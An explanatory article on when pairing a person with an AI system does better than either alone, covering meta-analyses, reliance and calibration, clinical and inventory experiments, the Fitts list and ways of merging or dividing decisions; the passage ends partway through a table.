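# Human and machine strengths: how to tell in advance whether pairing a person with an AI system will help

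## What does it mean for a person and an AI system to complement each other?

An organisation considering an AI system for work its staff now do can leave the work to the staff, hand it to the AI, or have the two do it together. Human–AI complementarity means that a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. Some researchers call this synergy.

In breast screening in the United Kingdom, two people normally read each mammogram. A screening service could keep both readers, pair one of them with software, or, at least in principle, let the software read alone. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing whether software can replace the second reader. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment to the EDITH trial of AI in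 screening, but warned that the software will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

In the 106 experiments that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Yet many organisations assume that the combination will always beat either alone, a belief that Wharton Human AI Research, in *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, describes as a cornerstone of current deployments. Deploying the combination doesn't show whether it helps, because the organisation sees only the combined results, as Khosravi and Huo (2026) point out in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*. To learn how the person or the AI would have done alone, it has to pay for a second attempt at the same cases.

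### Complementarity and augmentation

Complementarity always refers to a stated measure and a particular set of cases. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the definition as a condition on errors. Let L be the average error on the set, under whatever measure of error suits the task. The pair achieves complementarity when

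L(pair) < min{ L(person), L(AI) }.

Augmentation is a weaker claim. It requires only that L(pair) < L(person), so the AI's own performance does not enter into it.

A study can report a real benefit from AI assistance even when the AI alone would have done better still. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. Comparing only the first two figures would show a gain of 14 percentage points.

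The same pattern appears among trained clinicians. Khosravi and Huo reanalysed two studies, one of chest X-rays and one of melanoma, in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI support. The data covered 8,723 readings in six settings, and scores were higher the closer probability estimates were to the truth. In all six settings, clinicians scored higher with the AI than without it, but the AI alone scored higher still. In one X-ray setting, the clinicians' gain from AI support was smaller than its standard error. For melanoma, AI support raised the clinicians' score by 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1, leaving them 0.021 below the AI alone.

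Some studies have found complementarity between people and AI systems. *EpiScreen (2026)* describes a language-model system that looks for signs of epilepsy in health records. In part of its evaluation, neurologists judged 300 cases with and without the system. Residents, who are still in specialist training, were right on 79.3% alone and 88.0% with the AI, while attendings, who have finished training, went from 81.7% to 89.3%. The AI alone was right on 81.0%, so both groups did better with the AI than either they or the AI did alone. In the experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control (2026)*, human–AI teams scored an average of 0.534, against 0.484 for the better of the person alone and the AI alone. However, the person "alone" already had recommendations from a conventional optimisation program, as did the AI. Interpreting a claim of complementarity therefore requires knowing what help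 the person and the AI each had in the baselines.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration (2026)*, a mathematical model of AI assistance, relates the two standards to the AI's capability. As an AI improves, it passes one threshold above which it helps the person, and another above which it would do better without the person. In the model, complementarity, meaning that the pair beats both the person alone and the AI alone, is possible only if the threshold for helping is the lower of the two.

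### Advice, delegation and aggregation

A person and an AI system can work together in several ways. One is advice, where the AI suggests and the person decides. For example, a navigation app proposes a route, and the driver takes it or ignores it. Experimenters have mostly studied this arrangement. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

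In delegation, either the person or the AI decides each case, so there are never two judgments to combine. For example, a post office sorting machine reads the addresses it can and passes the other envelopes to a clerk. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, observe that most of the mathematical work on complementarity concerns delegation and largely doesn't apply when the person and the AI both judge every case.

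Aggregation combines two independent answers by a fixed rule. For example, a teacher and a program each mark an essay without seeing the other's mark, and the school records the average. Yes-or-no answers have no useful average, so a rule for them must settle disagreements another way. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule that accepts an answer if the person and the AI agree, and has a second person break the tie if they don't. The second person costs extra money, and was needed in 22% to 49% of cases across ten datasets.

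### A table of one hundred cases

Suppose a person and an AI each give yes-or-no answers on the same 100 cases, without seeing the other's answers. The person is right on 80, the AI is right on 85, and both are wrong on 8.

The other counts follow from those figures. At least one of the two is right on 100 − 8 = 92 cases. The sum 80 + 85 = 165 double-counts the cases where both are right, so both are right on 165 − 92 = 73. That leaves 80 − 73 = 7 cases that only the person gets right and 85 − 73 = 12 that only the AI gets right.

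| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 73 | 7 | 80 |
| **Person wrong** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The person and the AI disagree on 7 + 12 = 19 cases. If the pair always chose the right answer when they disagreed, they would score 92, which is the ceiling. The complementarity potential is the distance from the better partner's score to the ceiling, here 92 − 85 = 7 points. It equals the number of cases on which the weaker partner is right and the stronger one is wrong, which is why a weaker partner can still improve the result. It also depends on the error overlap, meaning how often the two are wrong on the same cases. With the same accuracies but 15 shared errors instead of 8, the person would be wrong on every case the AI got wrong, and the potential would be zero.

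Now suppose the pair can't tell who is right when they disagree, so they toss a coin. They get the 73 cases where both are right, plus on average half of the 19 disagreements, for a score of 73 + 9.5 = 82.5. This is 2.5 points better than the person alone, so the pairing succeeds by the standard of augmentation, but it is 2.5 points worse than the AI alone. Always siding with the AI would settle 12 of the 19 disagreements correctly and score 85, so the pair must settle at least 13 correctly, or 68%, to be more accurate than the AI alone.

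### Over-reliance, under-reliance and calibration

A pair can get a disagreement wrong in two ways. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting the AI when it is right. In the table, over-reliance can spoil up to 7 cases and under-reliance up to 12. Provided that the pair keeps every answer on which its members agree, its score is 92 minus the number of cases lost in these two ways. The realised gain, which is the pair's score minus the better partner's, is then

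realised gain = 7 − (cases lost to over-reliance) − (cases lost to under-reliance).

Seven such mistakes use up the whole potential, and an eighth makes the gain negative.

Berger and colleagues measured how people behave when an AI adviser contradicts them, using ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements on subjects including skin cancer, deepfakes and criminal rearrest. When the AI disagreed and was right, people adopted its answer in 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 80%. Applying these rates to the invented table gives only an illustration, because the accuracies in the datasets differ. The pair would answer correctly in about 4 of the 12 cases that only the AI gets right and in between 5 and 6 of the 7 that only the person gets right. Its score would be about 82.7, almost the same as the coin toss. Most of the loss comes from people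 rejecting correct advice, although warnings about AI assistance often focus on people trusting it too much.

To do better, the person needs some sign of who is likely to be right. Confidence is the obvious candidate, but it helps only if it is informative. Someone is calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so about nine in ten of the answers they give with 90% confidence are correct. The same definition applies to an AI that attaches a probability to its output. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI (2026)*, a study of radiologists, uses a measure called net confidence, which is average stated confidence minus accuracy. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average and right 90% of the time has a net confidence of 5 points. A value of zero is necessary for calibration but does not guarantee it, because overconfidence on hard cases can cancel underconfidence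 on easy ones. Many of the disagreements between the person and the AI are likely to be on hard cases.

### Potential and realised gain

Judging in advance whether a pairing will help therefore requires answering two questions. The first is whether the pairing has any potential, meaning that the weaker partner gets some cases right that the stronger one gets wrong. Anyone with independent answers from both partners, and the correct answers, can count these cases. The second is whether the pair will realise that potential, which depends on how the two combine their answers and whether anyone can tell, case by case, which answer to keep.

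An AI system can improve a person's work even when the two together do worse than AI alone. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study in which 101 American generalist physicians wrote management plans for cases modelled on real requests for specialist advice. The physicians scored higher with access to GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but still scored below leading models working alone. Chat transcripts showed that they had left out many of the AI's appropriate recommendations. If they had added every recommendation it made to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' plans and what GPT-5.4 offered in the chats. The physicians therefore missed much of the potential benefit of combining their work with the AI's. The size of that benefit is uncertain because the chats averaged 1.8 exchanges, and a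 model with a fuller prompt might have left less for the physicians to add.

Researchers count potential in different ways. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, include every case that the better partner gets wrong, even those that both get wrong, because discussion can produce an answer neither had. They imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that finds no cancer. The tumour is in fact benign, which the two might work out by pooling what they know. By this count the potential in the table is 15 points, of which they would call 7 inherent and 8 collaborative. The narrower figure of 7 is more useful before deployment, because nobody can tell in advance how many shared errors discussion would correct. There is also less reason to expect such corrections when the answers are only yes or no, because two partners who are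 both wrong have given the same answer, so no disagreement prompts them to look again.

### Choosing the standard and the measure

Complementarity is the right standard when the person, the AI or the two together could do the work. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a sensible measure where full automation cannot happen for legal, ethical or safety reasons. Berger and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight in high-stakes applications, and note that a human expert can bear legal responsibility in a way that an algorithm cannot. If the law requires a person to decide, a court or hospital needs to know whether its people decide better with the AI than without it. The AI's solo score is still useful for estimating how much accuracy is lost by requiring a person to decide, and how much room there is to improve the way people use the system. When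 an AI cannot finish the work alone, the person is the only baseline.

Accuracy is one of several measures, and the best option can depend on which measure is used. Accuracy gives a missed disease and a false alarm equal weight. Campagner and colleagues compare two rules for declaring a patient ill. One requires a positive diagnosis from both the person and the AI, and the other accepts a positive diagnosis from either. The first rule produces fewer false alarms but more misses than the second. Even when judged only on accuracy, which rule is better depends on how common the disease is.

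Workload can matter as much as accuracy when staff are scarce. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. A service short of radiologists might have adopted the system to reduce readings even if it had found no extra cancers.

Ferrario and colleagues add fairness, accountability and the effort of supervising the AI to the list, and warn that a gain in the overall figure can hide a loss for some group of patients. They also point out that complementarity only compares the pair with the person alone and the AI alone. A person who gets 52 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and an AI that gets 55 right achieve it if they get 58 right together, although that is hardly better than guessing. A person who follows an AI that never errs will be right every time, but the pair does not achieve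 complementarity because it cannot beat the AI alone.

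## How often do such pairings help, and what has predicted it?

The broadest evidence on how people and AI systems do together comes from meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched three research databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included experiments that reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together, with enough detail to work out how much the scores varied. The search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These papers described 106 experiments, which supplied 370 comparisons because many of them tested several conditions or used several measures.

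The entry rule excludes studies that compare only assisted and unassisted people, and studies of tasks that a person or an AI can manage only with the other's help.

### The average results

The experiments measured success in different units, such as the percentage of correct answers or the size of an error. To pool them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted every comparison to Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

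g = J × (average of the pair − average of the baseline) / SD

SD is the standard deviation of scores, pooled over the two groups, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences. A positive g means the pair did better than the baseline. For example, if test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the better partner averages 75, and the pair averages 72.7, then g is about −0.23.

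| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

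On average, the pairings achieved augmentation but not complementarity. The loss of 0.23 relative to the better partner does not depend on any single paper or experiment, since leaving out any one of them kept the average between −0.28 and −0.19. The gain of 0.64 over unaided people is less certain. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, as would be expected if journals publish successes more readily than failures. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern in the comparison with the better partner.

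The average doesn't show how often pairings succeed, and some of them did achieve complementarity. In Nature Human Behaviour's published review file, *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer doubted that a combination could improve on average performance when one partner dominates. The reply listed five papers that had found such an improvement.

### Who was better alone, and what the task was

By far the strongest predictor was which partner did better alone. When people did better than the AI, the pair beat both on average. When the AI did better, the pair did much worse than the AI alone, although people in those experiments still gained 0.74 over working unaided. Pairing a person with a much better AI therefore tends to produce a result that is impressive compared with the person alone but poor compared with the AI alone.

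The kind of task mattered too. About 85% of the comparisons used decision tasks, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options. Only 34 used creation tasks, in which participants produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The average gain on creation tasks could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks divide more naturally than decision tasks. For example, a person can supply the idea for an illustration and leave the AI to fill in the routine detail. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer, and the person then chose between them. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so they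 show almost nothing about whether dividing the work helps.

Several features that researchers have studied intensively did not significantly predict whether pairing helped. These were the type of participant and whether the AI explained its answers or showed its confidence.

### Hotel reviews, birds and satellite images

Who is better alone may matter so much because the person made the final decision in nearly all of these systems. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are more accurate than an AI are also better at deciding when to follow it. They illustrate this with two tasks from an experiment in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera and colleagues, 2023). A third task in the same experiment fits the explanation less well.

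| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Naming bird species | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Labelling satellite images | about 90% | 73% | no significant change |

Cabrera and colleagues wrote the AI's answers themselves so that every participant would see the same number of mistakes. The answers were right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases but on only 3 of 10 cases that belonged to two difficult types. For each task, one group of about 25 crowdworkers worked alone and another saw the AI's answers. A third group saw the answers and, on each difficult case, a warning that stated how often the AI was wrong on cases of that type. On the review and bird tasks, only the group with warnings did significantly better than people working alone.

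The results of the bird task count against the idea that more accurate people know when to trust themselves. One of the difficult types in the task was a pair of similar woodpeckers. Participants without any AI could tell the two apart, but those who saw the AI's answers without warnings did significantly worse, because they followed the AI even though they were able to correct it. Participants who saw warnings did about as well on the woodpeckers as people working alone, and still benefited from the AI's good answers on the ordinary birds.

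The warnings failed in a different way on the hotel reviews. They made no significant difference to accuracy on the difficult reviews, even though participants could have benefited from them without knowing anything about reviews. If an AI is right only 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A participant who accepted the AI's answer on ordinary reviews and reversed it on the difficult ones would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%, compared with the AI's 73%. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants didn't know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. The researchers had also told everyone that the AI was 90% accurate overall, which may have made participants slower to doubt it.

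With satellite images, people were much better than the AI but gained nothing overall from being paired with it. They were already right in about nine cases out of ten, so they had less room to improve.

Part of the pattern could arise even if accuracy and judgement about the AI had nothing to do with each other. When the person decides and tends to keep their own answer, the pair's score stays close to the person's. That costs little if the person is the better partner and a lot if the AI is. In the invented 100 cases of the previous section, the person was right on 80 and the AI on 85, and the pair scored about 82.7, or 2.3 points below the AI. Now exchange the two partners' accuracies, so that only the person is right on 12 cases and only the AI on 7. As before, people adopt the AI's answer in 34% of the cases that only it gets right, and abandon their own in 20% of those that only they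 get right:

85 + (0.34 × 7) − (0.20 × 12) ≈ 85.0

The pair goes from doing clearly worse than its better member to matching it, although the person is no better at recognising when the AI is right. This can explain some of the gap between −0.54 and +0.46. With these figures, it does not explain how a pair could outperform its better member, so better judgement may also contribute.

### What the experiments let people learn

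Someone who never finds out which answers were correct has little chance of learning when to rely on an AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the same 74 studies and records what opportunities participants had to learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on results. Only 10 of the 74 had a condition in which participants were shown the right answer after each case.

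The studies with feedback had somewhat better results against the better partner, averaging +0.12 compared with −0.17 without it, but the uncertainty around both figures included zero. The difference was sharper among studies in which the AI explained its answers:

| AI explanations | Comparisons | Average g against the better partner | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
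| With feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The loss without feedback is fairly well established, but the gain with feedback is tentative. A plausible mechanism is that an explanation gives a person something to check, and feedback lets them learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers. Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to side with a more accurate AI when they had informative signals to learn from, but not when they lacked them, in three studies that had published results for each case.

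None of the 74 studies tested feedback by giving it to some participants and not others, so the studies that offered it may have had other features that helped. Berger and colleagues checked a dozen such features one at a time, and the direction of the result held. But the crucial group had only 24 comparisons, so these checks do little to rule out other explanations. Feedback also has to be prompt and accurate to help much. A shop's stock planner sees within weeks whether an order was too large, but a radiologist reading screening scans may wait years to learn of a missed cancer.

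Experiments can also leave out information that participants need. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can blame people for a bad decision only if a perfectly rational person could have found the best decision from what the experiment provided. That person would need to know the options, how the researchers will score each outcome, and enough about the situation to estimate the probabilities. Of 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 met this requirement in even one experimental condition.

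They describe an imagined study in which participants decide whether to book flights with the help of an AI that predicts delays. Participants lose 50 cents for booking a late flight and the same amount for passing over one that is on time. They know that the AI is 80% accurate, but not how common delays are. Suppose the AI correctly classifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If 100 flights in 1,000 are late, it will predict a delay for 80 of them and for 180 punctual flights, so only 31% of its warnings are correct and participants should book despite a warning. If half of all flights are late, 80% of the warnings are correct and participants should not book after a warning. The AI also displays a confidence score, but the label leaves unclear what the score is a probability of. A researcher who counts every mistaken agreement with the AI as over-reliance would be faulting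 participants for not guessing how common delays are or what the score means.

This criticism mainly concerns why some pairs did worse than the AI, and doesn't change the fact that they did. But their results are weak evidence of how the same people would perform with proper information, and Berger and colleagues conclude that the experiments make the prospects for complementarity look worse than they are. How much this helps in practice depends on the workplace. If an employer doesn't tell staff how common the problem is or how past cases turned out, they work under the same conditions as people in the discouraging experiments.

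### Newer results with language models

Almost all of this evidence predates the widespread use of capable language models in ordinary work. Newer systems may pair better with people. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human supervision of AI, notes that the average loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

That improvement has not continued. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. By October 26, 2026, the new analysis covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People did better with AI than without it, by 0.53, but the pairs did worse than the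 better partner alone, by 0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding experiments with outlying results reduced that loss to 0.20.

The two meta-analyses agree closely, considering how different the systems were. Their intervals overlap, so the figures don't show that pairings have become worse. However, the newer estimate of complementarity comes from only 171 comparisons in 54 experiments, because most studies of generative AI never test the AI alone, and those that do may be unusual.

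In the newer data, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, both against people alone and against the better partner. This supports the earlier suspicion that dividing the work helps. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Berger and colleagues found a loss for explanations without feedback, but that finding uses a different baseline, and an explanation could raise people's accuracy while still leaving them below the AI.

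Reviews of medical studies have reached similar conclusions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone in the studies that tested both. AI help improved the quality of medical documentation, but 26% to 36% of the results contained factual errors. An analysis of 52 clinical studies, summarised on HIFA's health-information forum in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that full complementarity is rare.

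### An experiment in which the pair did better

The inventory experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, by Baek, Fu, Ma and Peng, is one of the clearer recent exceptions. In a classroom, 69 participants played games in which they chose how much of a product to order each period, using real sales data from a clothing retailer. Unsold stock cost money, and customers who found the shelf empty did not come back for the item. In one version, participants saw a language model's recommendation and written reasons, alongside the conventional program's figure, before deciding.

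With the language model's advice, participants scored about 10% more than the better of the two baselines described earlier. The result depended on how the two worked together. In another version, the language model placed the orders and participants could send it guidance every four periods. Scores in that version averaged 0.464, compared with 0.534 when participants made the decisions themselves.

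A class average can exceed both baselines without any individual achieving complementarity. Weak players might copy the AI while strong ones ignore it, so that each only matches the better of their own ability and the AI's. No participant played the same game both with and without the language model, so the researchers could not check this person by person, but they could calculate the minimum share of players who achieved complementarity. For example, if 70% of players would score no more than some amount using the better of their own play and the AI's, but only 40% score that low with its help, then at least 30% must have done better with the AI than either could alone. Across the three games, this minimum was 60%, 30% and 36%.

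The average benefit to individuals was clearly positive in one game but statistically indistinguishable from zero in the other two. Participants seem to have helped most by noticing things the language model sometimes missed, such as orders that would never arrive and seasonal changes in demand.

The 2024 results would not have predicted this success, because the language model working alone scored slightly higher than people working alone, at about 0.48 compared with 0.47. But participants could read the AI's reasons and saw the actual demand after every order, the combination of explanation and feedback that Berger and colleagues found promising. The experiment did not vary the feedback, so it can't show that this combination caused the success.

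### Using the averages as a forecast

The averages of −0.23 and −0.35 do not reliably predict how a new pairing will perform, because results differed so much between experiments. Statisticians measure this with I², the percentage of variation in results that does not come from the chance selection of participants. In the comparisons with the better partner, I² was 97.7% in the 2024 analysis and 93.8% in the 2026 one. The confidence intervals reflect only how well researchers know the average across past experiments, so the result of the next pairing could easily fall outside them.

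Knowing which partner is better and what kind of task it is should improve the forecast, but both predictors come from correlations across studies, and they are related to each other. In Vaccaro and colleagues' newer data, the AI was much better than people at decision tasks, but the two were closer on creation tasks. Some of the apparent disadvantage of pairing on decision tasks may therefore be due to the AI's lead, so recasting a decision as a creation task would not necessarily help.

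The size of the gap between the person and the AI may predict whether a pairing helps better than which of them is ahead. The partners were nearly level in the inventory games, as were the neurologists and the AI in the epilepsy study described earlier, and both pairings achieved complementarity. In the hotel-review task, where the pairing failed, the gap was 18 percentage points. Three examples don't establish a rule, but the gap is easy to measure before deployment. It also changes with every new model, so an AI that was nearly level with the staff can move far ahead of them. The inventory games used Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, while the agents that ran *AutoAnalysis* later the same year already used GPT-6 models.

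The 2024 average also applies mainly to cases where an AI advises and a person decides. Results are better when a fixed rule merges independent answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases, in which merged human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than those of either alone. Berger and colleagues consider it well documented that such statistical combinations can be more accurate than either the person or the AI. An organisation that can collect separate answers should not assume that combining them will bring the losses typical of AI advice.

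When an advisory AI system is clearly more accurate than its users, it is reasonable to expect at first that its advice will make them more accurate, but still less accurate than the AI alone. An organisation can revise that expectation by testing its staff and the AI separately on its own cases.

An organisation may not care most about average performance. One of the journal's reviewers objected that people often supervise an accurate AI to catch rare but serious mistakes, and that even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system. In their reply in the Nature Human Behaviour file, the authors accepted the point and recommended measures that weight errors by severity. Experiments of the usual size can hardly detect the benefit of catching such rare mistakes. In Cabrera and colleagues' study, each group had 25 people who judged 30 cases each, for a total of 750 judgements, so an error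 that occurs once in 1,000 cases would, on average, have appeared less than once per group.

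## Can the strengths of people and machines be listed in advance?

Averages from past experiments are a weak guide to any particular pairing. Another way to predict whether a pairing will help is to work out what people do well and what machines do well, and look for tasks that need both. The best-known attempt is the Fitts list of 1951. Paul Fitts, an American psychologist, edited a report on the future of air traffic control, whose authors had to consider which jobs in the system should go to people and which to machines. They summarised what each did better in eleven statements:

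| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
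| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Inductive reasoning is drawing a general rule from many observations, while deductive reasoning is working out what follows from given rules. Judgement here means something like the skill of an experienced controller who meets an unfamiliar emergency and draws on similar ones.

Read literally, the list implies that engineers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. According to a 1997 review cited in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011), the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for dividing work between people and machines. Researchers still study the list. *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025) examines how a person and a robot should divide a physical task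 that involves both position and force.

### Objections to the list

In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan accepted that the statements in such lists were correct, but argued that comparing people with machines was a mistake. He reasoned that an engineer can only compare them by describing a person's work in terms that also apply to a machine. Once that description is exact, someone can build a machine that does the work better, so the comparison always leads to replacing the person. Jordan thought people and machines were complementary. People are more flexible than machines but less consistent, so a designer should ask how each can make up for what the other lacks.

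Fitts had noticed the same problem a year earlier. He wrote that if engineers cannot build a machine that does something as well as a person, this shows only that psychologists do not yet understand how people do it. He also called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". Modern AI makes the problem worse, because a system can learn from examples to do a task that nobody has managed to describe.

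A list of strengths also shows only which partner is better on average at a kind of task, while the potential of a pairing depends on which individual cases each partner gets right. In the earlier table of 100 cases, the AI was more accurate overall, so following the Fitts list literally would mean giving it all 100 and losing the 7 that only the person got right.

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a machine can't simply take over part of a person's job and leave the rest unchanged. MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for lists of this kind. Dekker and Woods would ask how to make people and machines "get along together" instead of who does what.

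A test of staff before deployment can overestimate what they will contribute later, because people may lose skill at a task once a machine does it for them. A pilot who flies by hand every day may be very good at it, and an airline might count on that skill if the autopilot fails. After years of relying on the autopilot, however, the pilot may have lost some of the skill.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list against much of this criticism. They point out that the 1951 report warned that pilots could lose their manual skills, and that people might be unable to take over from a machine they had only been monitoring. Its authors also compared people only with "present-day machines" and said they could not foresee what later ones would do. De Winter and Dodou add that an engineer cannot use theories about teamwork between people and machines to decide whether to automate a particular function.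 In their view, the list is a good general explanation of what engineers have chosen to automate, which is a more modest use than predicting whether a particular person and a particular AI will do better together.

### The broken leg

A person who usually predicts less well than a machine can still improve on its prediction by knowing a relevant fact that the prediction leaves out. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who compared expert judgement with statistical formulas, gave a famous example in the 1950s. Suppose a formula predicts, from facts about a professor, that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, even if it predicts his cinema visits better than they do on most nights.

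Designers have good reasons to leave facts like a broken leg out of a formula. Broken legs are rare, so past data may contain too few of them to estimate their effect, and too many other rare events could keep someone at home for designers to list them all. A person can recognise many of these events when they happen without having listed them beforehand.

But people can also overrule a formula when they have no such fact. Suppose a formula gives yes-or-no answers and is right 90% of the time, and a person overrules it in 40 cases. In 10 of them, the person knows something decisive and the formula is wrong. The other 30 merely look unusual, and the formula is right in 90% of them, or 27. The person corrects 10 + 3 = 13 errors but introduces 27, so the pair makes 14 more errors than the formula alone. If the person had overruled it only in the 10 cases with a decisive fact, the pair would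 have made 10 fewer errors than the formula alone.

For yes-or-no answers, overruling the AI improves accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it. The more accurate the AI is, the stronger a person's reason for overruling it needs to be.

### Where the differences can lie

A more recent list, *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, 2022), groups differences between people and machines by four steps in making a decision. It draws on research in psychology and machine learning (ML), and covers decisions that depend only on predicting an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan.

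The person and the AI may be predicting different things. Some hospitals used a program that estimated patients' need for care from their past costs of care, because costs were easy to find in the data. This contributed to worse decisions about care for Black patients than for white patients. Doctors and nurses think of need differently, so they could notice patients whose costs were low but whose needs were high. An evaluation that used costs as the correct answer would count those judgements as mistakes, so an organisation should check what its data measures before concluding that the AI is more accurate.

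**Input.** The person and the AI may have different information. A doctor can see how ill a patient looks, which is hard to record in a form that a model can use. Meehl's broken-leg case is another example.

**Internal processing.** People and machines may draw different conclusions from the same information. Rastogi and colleagues say people rely on beliefs about cause and effect, which let them learn from very few examples. For instance, a shop manager who hears that a supplier has gone bankrupt can expect empty shelves without having seen a bankruptcy before. But people sometimes see a cause where there is only a coincidence. Machine-learning systems find statistical patterns in large datasets and can detect smaller differences between numbers than people can.

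People and machines may differ in their output, meaning what they can do with their conclusions. In child protection, a model might only be able to recommend whether to investigate a report, based on the information already available. The person screening the report can call others involved in the case to find out more before deciding.

These differences may make a pairing helpful, but an organisation still has to check whether they apply to its own staff and system. Rastogi and colleagues complain that many experiments skip this step, for example by giving untrained people tasks that require expertise. Even a difference that does apply may not help. For example, a doctor and a program can reason in quite different ways and still miss the same tumours.

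### Merging answers or dividing up the cases

Knowing how two partners differ can also help in deciding how to combine them. Rastogi and colleagues study this with a model in which the joint answer to each case is a weighted average:

joint answer = (w<sub>person</sub> × person's answer) + (w<sub>AI</sub> × AI's answer)

The two weights are each between 0 and 1, add up to 1, and can change from case to case. If a person values a house at $400,000 and an AI values it at $500,000, a weight of 0.3 for the person and 0.7 for the AI gives a joint estimate of $470,000. If either partner has a weight of 1, that partner decides the case alone, so the model covers both aggregation and delegation.

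Two measures describe how the weights are distributed. The within-case measure is high when both partners contribute to each answer:

within-case measure = 1 − average of (w<sub>person</sub> − w<sub>AI</sub>)²

The across-case measure is the variance of the weights, which is high when some cases depend mostly on the person and others mostly on the AI:

across-case measure = average of (w<sub>person</sub> − average w<sub>person</sub>)²

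Rastogi and colleagues illustrate them with four equally likely cases:

| Person's weight in the four cases | Within-case | Across-case |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 (the AI decides everything) | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 (each decides half) | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 (every answer is merged) | 0.84 | 0 |

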